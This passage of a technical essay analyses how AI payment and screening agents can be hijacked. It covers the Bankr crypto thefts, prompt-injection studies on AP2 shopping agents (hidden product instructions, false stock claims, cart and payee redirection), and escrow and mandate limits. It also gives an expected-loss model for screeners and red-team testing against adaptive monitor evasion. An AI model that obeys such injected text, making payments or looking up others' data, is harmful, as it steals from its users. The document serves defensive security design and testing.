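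Bankr later said that about 80% of the money had come back. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed this account, saying the offer to return the money came only after community members had obtained the thief's personal details. TodayOnChain reports that Bankr stopped acting on replies on X and added optional controls on which network addresses may connect and what an API key may do. Only the first change would clearly have stopped this theft, because the order came through a reply on X.

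In the second theft, which Bankr announced on 19 May (20 May in some time zones), an attacker got into 14 wallets. Bankr paused transactions and promised to reimburse all losses, but did not give a cause in its announcement. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* quotes Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, who thought the attacker had probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. SlowMist presents this as fact in its public list of hacks.

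This explanation is still a conjecture, and it doesn't account for a lot. An order from Grok's account should reach only Grok's wallet, not 14 others. If Bankr had already stopped acting on replies, the old route should have been closed too.

The size of the second loss is also uncertain. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* puts it at $150,000, and SlowMist's list puts it at $440,000. The higher figure matches the amount Yu Xian found in three wallets linked to the attacker, but those wallets may also have held money from elsewhere.

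### Small payments and long lists

CryptoSlate names spending limits, a list of permitted recipients and human confirmation as controls that could have stopped the first theft at its last step. The first two work without anyone watching, but a spending limit has to cap the total as well as each payment.

In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler tested whether 26 models would follow instructions on a web page to make a payment, and four did. The sums were small enough to pass the usual limits. Suppose a payment service allows at most $10 per payment. A hijacked agent could still send away $1,000 in 200 payments of $5. A cap of $25 a day would stop it after the fifth payment.

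The cap applies to each day, so the total loss can reach the cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. If the firm first sees the payments on a monthly bank statement, a $25 cap allows a loss of up to $750. If the cap resets at midnight, a hijacked screener can also spend $25 just before the reset and another $25 just after it, which a rolling 24-hour window would prevent. The service also has to add each payment to the total before it checks the next one. Otherwise, 200 simultaneous requests could all be checked against the same outdated total and approved.

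A cap is less useful for the firm's real payments, because it must be at least as high as the most the firm legitimately spends in a day. If the firm sometimes pays for five translations in a day, at $200 each, the cap has to be $1,000 a day. A hijacked agent could then empty the $10,000 wallet in ten days. Keeping less money in the wallet helps, because the loss can't exceed the balance even if every other control fails.

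A list of permitted payees would block the $5,000 transfer in the example. The payment service would pay only accounts that an employee has entered in the firm's records, and the screening agent could not change those records. The employee should confirm a new account number with the supplier by a separate route rather than copy it from a message the agent forwarded.

But the dishonest translator gets onto the list as soon as the firm hires him. After that, a hijacked agent can pay him again and again, up to the cap. The firm wants a limit for each job that allows only one payment of $200 to one translator.

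### An escrow with one payee

Escrow can impose that limit. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow for jobs between agents. It is still a draft. The escrow runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, as a smart contract, which is a program that holds tokens and moves them according to its code. Each job has a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator whose verdict releases or refunds the money. The translation job would run like this:

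1. The firm's payment service opens the job as the client. It names the screening agent as evaluator and sets an expiry time.
2. The service enters the translator's account as the provider. Once the price is set at $200, it funds the job, and the contract moves $200 from the wallet into escrow.
3. The translator submits a fingerprint of his file. The file itself travels separately, so the screening agent's software should check that the two match.
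4. The screening agent marks the job completed, and the contract pays the translator, minus any fees. If the agent rejects the work instead, the contract refunds the firm.
5. If the agent gives no verdict before the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund, and the job ends as expired.

Only the evaluator can mark a job completed. The firm can't take its money back between funding and expiry, which protects a translator who has started work. If the screening agent stalls, the system fails closed and refunds the firm. An honest translator who has delivered his file then gets nothing, and the standard has no appeal process.

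The specification does fix the payee. The client can enter a provider only while the job is open and has no provider yet. The job can't be funded without a provider, and no function changes the provider afterwards. The command that completes a job takes the job's number, an optional reason and optional extra data. It has no field for an account or an amount, because the contract reads both from its own record.

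This makes a large difference to what the translator gains from a hijacking.

| What the hijacked agent tries | If it holds the $10,000 wallet | If it can only rule on the $200 escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Send $5,000 to an outside account | The wallet pays | It has no command for this |
| Keep paying until the money runs out | The firm loses $10,000 | The contract pays once |
| Approve a worthless translation | The firm loses $200 | The firm loses $200 |
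| Reject a good translation | The translator goes unpaid | The translator goes unpaid |

The hijacking is just as likely as before, but the most a hijacker can take from the firm falls from $10,000 to $200. A contract with a reversed liability clause could still cost the firm far more.

The comparison works only if the client and the evaluator are separate. If the screening agent also opens and funds jobs, a hijacker can make it open a $10,000 job, name the attacker as provider and itself as evaluator, and approve the job immediately. The payment service therefore has to create the jobs, using prices and accounts from the firm's records.

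The evaluator's key also needs protection. If one key covers 50 open jobs, an agent that can use it freely can rule on all of them, which again puts $10,000 at risk. The translator would be paid only for jobs where he is the provider, but he might have bid on many of them under different names. Ordinary software should hold the key and accept only one verdict from each instance of the agent, for the job that instance was started to check.

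### Gaps in the reference code

The sample code that Crapis and colleagues publish with the standard weakens some of these guarantees. Under the specification, the client must state the price it expects when it funds a job, and the contract must refuse if the recorded price differs. The sample code leaves out this check and lets only the provider set the price.

The translator could therefore agree on $200 and raise the price to $5,000 just before the firm's funding command takes effect. The contract would then take $5,000 from the wallet if the firm had permitted it to take that much. The payment service can prevent this by permitting the contract to take exactly $200 for each job.

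The code also pays the evaluator a fee, but only for approving. With a 5% fee, an evaluator for hire earns $10 by approving the translation and nothing by rejecting it. Approving also takes less work than finding errors. An administrator sets this fee and a separate platform fee, which together can total up to 100%, and the contract applies the rates in force at approval. The administrator could therefore raise the evaluator's fee after the firm has funded the job, and the translator's money would go to the evaluator. The administrator can also replace the contract's code, so keeping the payee fixed depends on whoever holds that role.

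*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), which tests the reference escrow, reports that the evaluator can still complete a job after the expiry time if nobody has claimed the refund. The firm's software should therefore claim the refund as soon as the job expires.

The same work tests evaluators that are smart contracts. The job was to compute a document's fingerprint, and the evaluator recomputed it and accepted the result only if the two matched. A translator's hidden text can't hijack such an evaluator, because no language model reads it. But this works only when software can check whether the answer is right, which it can't do for a legal translation.

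### When the provider is also the evaluator

A fixed payee gives no protection if the payee controls the verdict. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for proposed standards, a developer relayed another participant's objection that one person can act as both provider and evaluator by using two addresses. That person can submit useless work, approve it and collect the money. The job is then recorded as completed normally, so a reputation system based on such records will count it in that person's favour.

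A hijacking has the same effect for a single job, because the translator's text decides the verdict. The objection is more serious for a firm that hires an outside evaluator, because the translator can set up the fraud without fooling any model.

The firm could use its own screening agent, since the standard allows the client to be the evaluator. But a dishonest client can receive good work from the translator, reject it and get a refund.

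The developer suggested that the standard state openly that it assumes independent roles. He also suggested adding an arbitrator who can re-examine a disputed verdict, and a common way for contracts to query outside services about whether two addresses seem to belong to the same person. Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion replied that a contract can check that two addresses differ, but not whether they belong to different people. The outside service would have to infer that from behaviour, such as whether both addresses got their first money from the same wallet.

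That participant preferred to draw the evaluator at random from a pool of people who have each deposited money, called a stake. The client then can't choose himself, and a dishonest provider needs the draw to pick an evaluator he controls. Suppose he controls 5 of 100 equally likely evaluators. Each job has a 5% chance of reaching one of them, so he needs 20 jobs on average for one success. If a rejected delivery costs him almost nothing, he may keep trying.

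Another reply in the *ERC-8183* discussion considers slashing, in which an evaluator loses some or all of its stake after a bad verdict. Suppose an evaluator gains $200 from a false approval and has a 10% chance of losing its whole stake. The stake must then exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. The client could also use the loss of the stake as evidence for an insurance claim. But someone must first establish that the verdict was wrong, which is as hard as checking the translation.

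Random selection has two further drawbacks for the firm. The firm would have to show a confidential contract to a stranger. And if most evaluators in the pool use the same language model, a file that hijacks one will probably hijack many others.

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) adds the risks of bribery and of attackers flooding the pool with evaluators under false identities. It also describes an attacker who inserts his own evaluator into a job while the evaluator is still being assigned. The basic ERC-8183 contract doesn't allow this last attack, because the client names the evaluator when opening the job and no function changes it later. A system that adds random assignment would have to prevent it separately.

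### What a signed mandate proves

AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, puts the spending limits in a document that the user signs, and the companies handling the payment check those limits. Version 0.2, from April 2026, uses two kinds of these documents, called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised paying for it. AP2 doesn't hold the money back until someone has checked the work.

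AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to sign for a purchase. If the user is present, he sees and approves the final purchase on a screen that no language model may control. If he is absent, he signs an "open" mandate beforehand that states his limits and names the agent's key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one particular purchase. Whoever receives the two mandates must check, in ordinary code, that the right agent signed and that the purchase is within the limits.

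The firm could sign an open Payment Mandate that names translator A as the only payee, allows up to $200 and expires on Friday. If the screening agent is hijacked and signs a $5,000 payment to an outside account, both the payee and the amount will fail the check. But a $200 payment to translator A will pass even if his translation is bad.

Valid mandates therefore prove that the user approved certain limits, that the named agent signed a purchase within them, and that nobody has altered the documents since. They are useful evidence in a dispute, but they don't prove that the agent had good reasons for its choice. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond the Mandate*, which catalogues 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight of them as high in at least one of five possible set-ups. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to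 examine.

Spending limits can fail if software misreads their units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount limit in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Another example gives 20000 for $200. Software that reads 20000 as dollars would allow $20,000.

Another risk is that a hijacked agent signs several payments under one open mandate. The document also defines a total budget, but this works only if the verifier keeps a running total. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* relies partly on the agent itself to prevent such reuse. It requires the part of the agent that runs on a language model to avoid signing overlapping payments, even though AP2 treats every such agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies "may" reject the duplicates but don't have to. If a company accepts them, five signatures under the firm's $200 mandate would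 send translator A $1,000. The firm should therefore ask its payment company whether it enforces single use.

### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026), the first attack study on AP2, was small. It tested a shopping agent with a request for basketball shoes. The agent ranked one product first in all ten trials when that product's description contained a hidden instruction, and in none of the ten without it. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' payment data and succeeded twice.

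Louck and colleagues extended this work using AP2's sample software. Besides the claim about stock or a product's lineage that steered agents to a more expensive item, they tested two other attacks. In one, a merchant's text told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods, and the agent did so in 45 of 50 trials. In the other, the text changed the cart by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment, which worked in 28 of 50 trials.

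These figures are for the most effective wording Louck and colleagues found. Over three rounds of rewriting, the lookup attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and the cart attack's rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. The model was also small and cheap, though it is the default in AP2's sample agents.

Better models didn't reliably solve the problem. The claim about stock or lineage fooled all 17 Google models tested, between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, and fooled GPT-5.5 41.1% of the time. It fooled Claude Opus 5 only 1.2% of the time. Opus 5 often checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was unavailable, and a screening agent should check a translator's claims in the same way.

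Google's consumer assistant ignored one such claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it followed the claim in all 12 trials. A similar page without the sentence never changed the assistant's recommendation. A screening agent gets nearly all its risky text from files and pages it opens itself.

Louck and colleagues then tested how much the limits in a mandate would have helped. AP2's sample agent for users who are present leaves these limits empty, and the software permits everything when a list is empty. The researchers applied limits to carts that attacks had already corrupted, with the following results.

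| What the attack changed | Successful attacks | Control applied | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment | 634 | List of permitted payees | All |
| Raised the price | 534 | Ceiling at the original price | All |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | Ceiling at the original price | None |

The perfect scores show only that the checks work as written, because the attacker's account was never on the list and the raised price was always above the ceiling. Louck and colleagues haven't yet tried the claim about stock or lineage on a live agent with the limits switched on.

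They propose catching the added items by comparing the cart with a saved copy of what the merchant displayed. Any line that wasn't in the listing, or whose price has changed, blocks the purchase. The firm can likewise compare the translator's invoice with the bid it accepted. Neither a mandate nor this comparison stops the lookup attack, because the agent asks for the payment methods before any cart exists. To prevent that attack, the wallet should identify the customer from his login, so that the agent can't name anyone else's account.

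None of these checks catches an agent that has been talked into a worse choice, as some buyers' agents were in *Magentic Marketplace*, because every item in the cart is real and has the right price. Louck and colleagues propose asking the user for confirmation when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated purchases they tried it on. It also flagged 16 of 24 honest purchases in which the more expensive product was the right one. It didn't flag the other eight because it doesn't ask for confirmation when the user has set a budget.

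Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing the protection. That seems wrong for any manipulation that stays within the budget. If the firm authorises up to $200, one translator offers good work for $120, and the dishonest one talks the agent into paying him $195, the firm won't be asked about the payment.

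## When does adding a screening agent lower the total risk?

Adding a screening agent lowers the total risk when it prevents more loss than attackers can cause by hijacking it. A $200 escrow keeps the loss from hijacking small, but a firm with such an escrow may still do better with a simpler check or no check at all.

### What the two sides argue

People who favour screening point out that a separate agent can specialise. It can compare a translated contract with the original, clause by clause, which an agent with many other duties may never do. When a new attack appears, the firm can update its checks in one place and search one log for earlier attempts.

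*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's AI Safety Institute, gives this view some support. Its controls include a final check of the whole output against the user's original request, because agents in a chain often check only their own step. It also cites a study in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier agents' errors.

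Critics reply that a second model gives attackers a second target with the same weakness. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys attacks on models that judge other systems' output, including one that uses automated optimisation to write the injection. It also describes judges that solve a question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they were given. Larger models did this more, so a more capable screener may not be more robust. Agents built for security work can also be compromised. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined agents that probe other systems for weaknesses and found recurring flaws that would let a system under test take over the agent's own machine.

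The critics also worry that people become less careful once work is labelled "checked". Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers come to over-trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. They rely on general research about people and automation, and nobody has yet measured how much a screening agent's approval changes what an employee does next.

### A simple model of the loss

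Suppose the translator's file is malicious and the firm has another agent, which files approved documents and emails them to clients. Let *q* be the chance that the file hijacks this agent, and *U* the resulting loss. Without screening, the expected loss is *qU*.

Now add a screener that catches a share *d* of malicious files. The file hijacks the screener itself with probability *h*, and the firm then loses *S*. The expected loss becomes

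(1 − *d*)*qU* + *hS*.

With the invented figures *q* = 0.10, *U* = $1,000, *d* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.05, the expected loss without screening is $100. If the screener can lose only the $200 in escrow, screening reduces the expected loss to $20 + $10 = $30. If the screener holds the $10,000 wallet, the expected loss is $20 + $500 = $520, even though the screener still catches 80% of the attacks.

Screening breaks even when *S* = *dqU*/*h*, which is $1,600 here. A firm that can't estimate *h* well can still use this formula to find how low *h* must be for screening to help. With the $10,000 wallet, *h* would have to be below 0.8%, and few firms could be confident of that.

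These losses are per malicious file, but wrongly blocking honest files also costs money. If 1% of files are malicious, as in the earlier detector example, saving $70 on each malicious file is worth $0.70 per file received. Wrongly blocking 2.3% of honest files, at $100 each, costs about $2.28 per file received, so automatic blocking would cost more than it saved. If an employee could instead clear each false alarm for $10, that cost would fall to about $0.23 and screening would save money overall.

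The formula also leaves out the value of catching bad translations, which may be the firm's main reason for having a screener. That benefit doesn't depend on anyone attempting a hijacking.

### When approval makes the next agent less careful

The formula uses the same *q* with and without screening. But the firm's own agent may be easier to hijack when the screener has approved a file, particularly if the agent treats the screener's messages as orders. If *q* rises from 0.10 to 0.30 for approved files, the expected loss with the $200 screener rises from $30 to $70. If *q* reaches 0.45, screening no longer lowers the expected loss.

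The weaker the screener, the less *q* has to rise before the firm would be better off without it. If the screener catches only half of the malicious files, the threshold is 0.18. *U* can rise too, because a firm that believes its documents are clean may give the agent more authority.

The firm can partly counter this effect by limiting each approval to what the screener checked. For example, an approval of "Translation accurate" gives the next agent no reason to obey instructions in the file.

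### Do two models miss the same attacks?

The formula also assumes that the files the screener misses are no more likely than others to hijack the firm's own agent. That is doubtful if both agents run on the same model, since a text that gets past the screener may well work on the firm's agent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same input. In the notation used here, the chance that a file gets past the screener and also hijacks the agent is

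(1 − *d*)*q* + ρ√(*d*(1 − *d*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. With the invented figures, this is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. If ρ = 0, the loss from missed files is $20, as before. If ρ is 0.67, the highest value these figures allow, the loss is $100. Every file that could hijack the agent then gets past the screener, and all the files it catches would have done no harm.

Direct evidence on ρ for this pairing is lacking, but Yang (2026) measured something close to it in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules each decided whether to allow 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as deleting a database. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked.

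Two of the models, both from Anthropic, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%. Combined with one of these models, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Adding a model from another vendor didn't solve the problem of shared errors. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together stopped only as much as 1.26 independent judges would have. The models erred together more often than independent judges would, and Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of that excess to some actions being harder to judge than others, depending on how difficulty is measured.

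The median correlation between two models was 0.43 when Yang counted a request for human review as a miss. With ρ at 0.43, the loss from missed files rises from $20 to about $72, and the total with *S* at $200 rises to $82. Screening still helps, but the break-even *S* falls to about $570.

Yang's figures may overstate how well the rules work, because the test cases came from the project that developed them. The tests also didn't include attacks adapted to either the rules or the models. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on cloud and identity tasks they didn't cover. On another team's collection of risky commands, every checker missed most cases, and combining rules with a model got only about halfway to the result expected if their misses were independent.

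Studies of ordinary questions also find that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate models won't necessarily make two checkers more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people.

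Hijacking differs from a wrong forecast, but the public injection contest also showed that models share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked on nine models and 21 of the 41 target behaviours. They identified the group afterwards from successful attempts, so it doesn't show how common shared weaknesses are.

### One screener for many firms

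A commercial screener may serve thousands of firms, which raises the worst-case loss more than the average loss. Suppose 1,000 firms each face one attack, with *h* = 0.05 and *S* = $200. If each firm has its own screener and the hijackings are independent, about 50 firms lose $200 each, and the total loss will usually be between $7,000 and $13,000. If they all use one screener and the same attack works on either every firm or none, the average total is still $10,000, but there is a 5% chance of losing $200,000 at once.

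*h* probably won't stay the same, either. An attack that costs $5,000 to develop and steals $200 from each firm becomes worthwhile when it can be used against 1,000 firms, so the shared screener will attract more capable attackers. Its software supply chain is also a shared weakness, as the poisoned LiteLLM update showed for routers. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can vet its own agents rigorously and still be compromised through infrastructure it doesn't own.

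A large operator can afford better testing, and an attack on one customer can alert it to protect the others. If it stops the attack after ten firms, its customers lose a total of $2,000 instead of $200,000. The alert helps only if the operator reacts faster than the attack spreads, and the attacker can send his file to every customer in the same minute.

Separate screeners may still share weaknesses if the 1,000 firms build them all on the same model, and no single operator will see the attacks across all the firms. A shared service may be safer than separate screeners if it uses a separate agent and separate credentials for each job and updates only a few customers at a time.

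### A gateway, more screeners, or none

The table shows other ways the firm could spend its effort. It uses the same invented figures and assumes that the files the screeners miss are as likely to hijack the firm's own agent as the files they catch would be.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per malicious file |
|---|---|
| No protection | $100 |
| One screener that can lose $200 | $30 |
| Two screeners that must both approve, with independent errors | $4.50 |
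| Two screeners that must both approve, with a correlation of 0.43 | $15.50 |
| No screener, but a gateway limits the agent's possible loss to $200 | $20 |
| The gateway and one screener | $14 |

In this example, a gateway that reduces *U* from $1,000 to $200 lowers the risk more than a screener that catches 80% of attacks. With the gateway in place, the screener prevents only another $6 of hijacking losses, so its value depends mainly on how well it judges translations.

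*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared rule-based enforcement with guardrails in a simulation. As the simulated model became easier to hijack, the attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 98.2% against a guardrail, but only from 0.5% to 7.7% against one of the defences that enforce rules outside the model. This difference partly follows from the simulation's assumptions, because a fixed rule produces the same result whichever model proposes the action.

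The quality of the rules matters a great deal, though. A simple allowlist would have let through 27 of the 33 attack variants that worked, while a hardened monitor would have let through 6. A gateway also can't judge a translation. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes the system whose rules Yang tested, acknowledges that a model alone doesn't beat the rules on familiar cases, but argues for using a model where the rules don't generalise.

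A second screener helps most if it works differently from the first. In Yang's tests, adding the rules to three models caught 86 actions that those models had missed, while adding a fourth model caught 22. These are totals over the four possible groups of three. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports, from preliminary experiments, that committees of judges from one model family reduced injection attacks much less than mixed committees did.

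A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer. For payments, requiring every screener's approval avoids this problem but blocks more honest work.

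Going without a screener makes sense when the firm's own agent can do little harm and someone checks the work anyway. If a firm's lawyer reads every translation before payment, a screener may add no benefit, and one more system would handle the firm's contracts.

### Testing for losses

The firm should run complete jobs with test money and invented documents, once with the screener and once without, and add up for each run what the attackers took and what it cost to block honest work. Measuring only the share of attacks caught isn't enough, because that share is 80% for both the screener that reduces the loss to $30 and the one that raises it to $520.

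The same runs can provide each number in the formula, although *S* should come from the screener's permissions because a few test runs may not include the worst thing the screener could do. To find out whether approval raises *q*, testers can give the firm's agent identical malicious files with and without an approval attached. To measure the relevant *d*, they should first collect files that hijack this agent and then see how many the screener stops.

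It takes many attempts to show that hijackings are rare. To show with 95% confidence that *h* is below the 0.8% required for the $10,000 wallet, testers would need about 375 attempts without a success. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

The testers must therefore be able to adapt. In the simulation of rule-based enforcement, a naive and a hardened monitor performed equally well until the attacker systematically varied the form of his requests. He then got past the naive monitor within 25 attempts in 84.6% of cases, and past the hardened one in 30.8%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar result with jailbreaks, attacks that make a model produce harmful text. With their guard model in place, one automated method succeeded in 3% of attacks, while another succeeded in 19% with a thirtieth of the search effort.

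Alotaibi and Ahmed also show why testers should attack the whole system with all its safeguards running. Estimates that combined the results for separate safeguards were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell. In one test, the estimated refusal rate for harmless requests was 60%, but the full set of safeguards refused 83%. The models were old and small, so the exact rates may not apply to a current screener.

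Counting a request for human review as a success reversed five of Yang's conclusions, because one model produced such requests much more often than the others. A firm should count a request as a catch only if someone will actually do the review. Yang also found that when he requested Claude Opus 5, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. Usually the only sign was a field in the record of each call. A test result applies to the model that answered, so the firm should record which version answered and repeat the test when the version changes.

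### Putting a compromised agent in the chain

Reid and colleagues propose testing the whole system with one agent artificially compromised, because tests of single agents can't reliably show how an attack spreads. At the firm, testers could replace the translator's agent with one they control and give it time to probe the screener. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly includes a compromised worker agent that sends malicious messages to its orchestrator.

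The firm should also run the test with the screener itself compromised. Testers can replace its model with a program that always does what the attacker wants, while leaving its permissions unchanged. Whatever they can then steal, leak or approve directly measures *S*. Because this test doesn't require a successful injection, it can reveal a dangerous set of permissions even when the screener's model is very resistant to injection.

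*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracing how a planted attack spreads from agent to agent, then testing the controls. For example, an attacker might keep each payment just below an automatic cut-off or deceive the employee who approves exceptions. Reid and colleagues suggest testing these employees by slipping known bad cases into their normal queue and counting how many they catch. This would also show whether they have become less careful since the screener was introduced.

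### Who could run the tests

Who can run such a test depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The firm can test its own screener, payment service and filing agent at any time, but it can't make a translator let it test his agent.

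A marketplace could require every participant to join regular tests as a condition of its terms, and it could provide an isolated copy of the market for them. Reid and colleagues propose both measures. But the marketplace may earn a fee from each completed job, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about a screener that approves too much. An outside tester with the right to publish its results would be more credible. The government institutes that helped with the Gray Swan contest are candidates, since they have already tested models from competing developers.

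A dishonest translator can also submit a well-behaved agent for testing and use a different one for real jobs. Joint testing is therefore better at finding unexpected interactions between honest agents than at identifying dishonest ones. The testers still have to supply the compromised agent.

On the open internet, nobody can compel anyone to take part in a joint test. The firm can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet and test against them, but the results will depend on how well it guesses. Reid and colleagues describe shared arenas for agents from many organisations as an open research problem, and they report no results from a joint test of the kind they propose.
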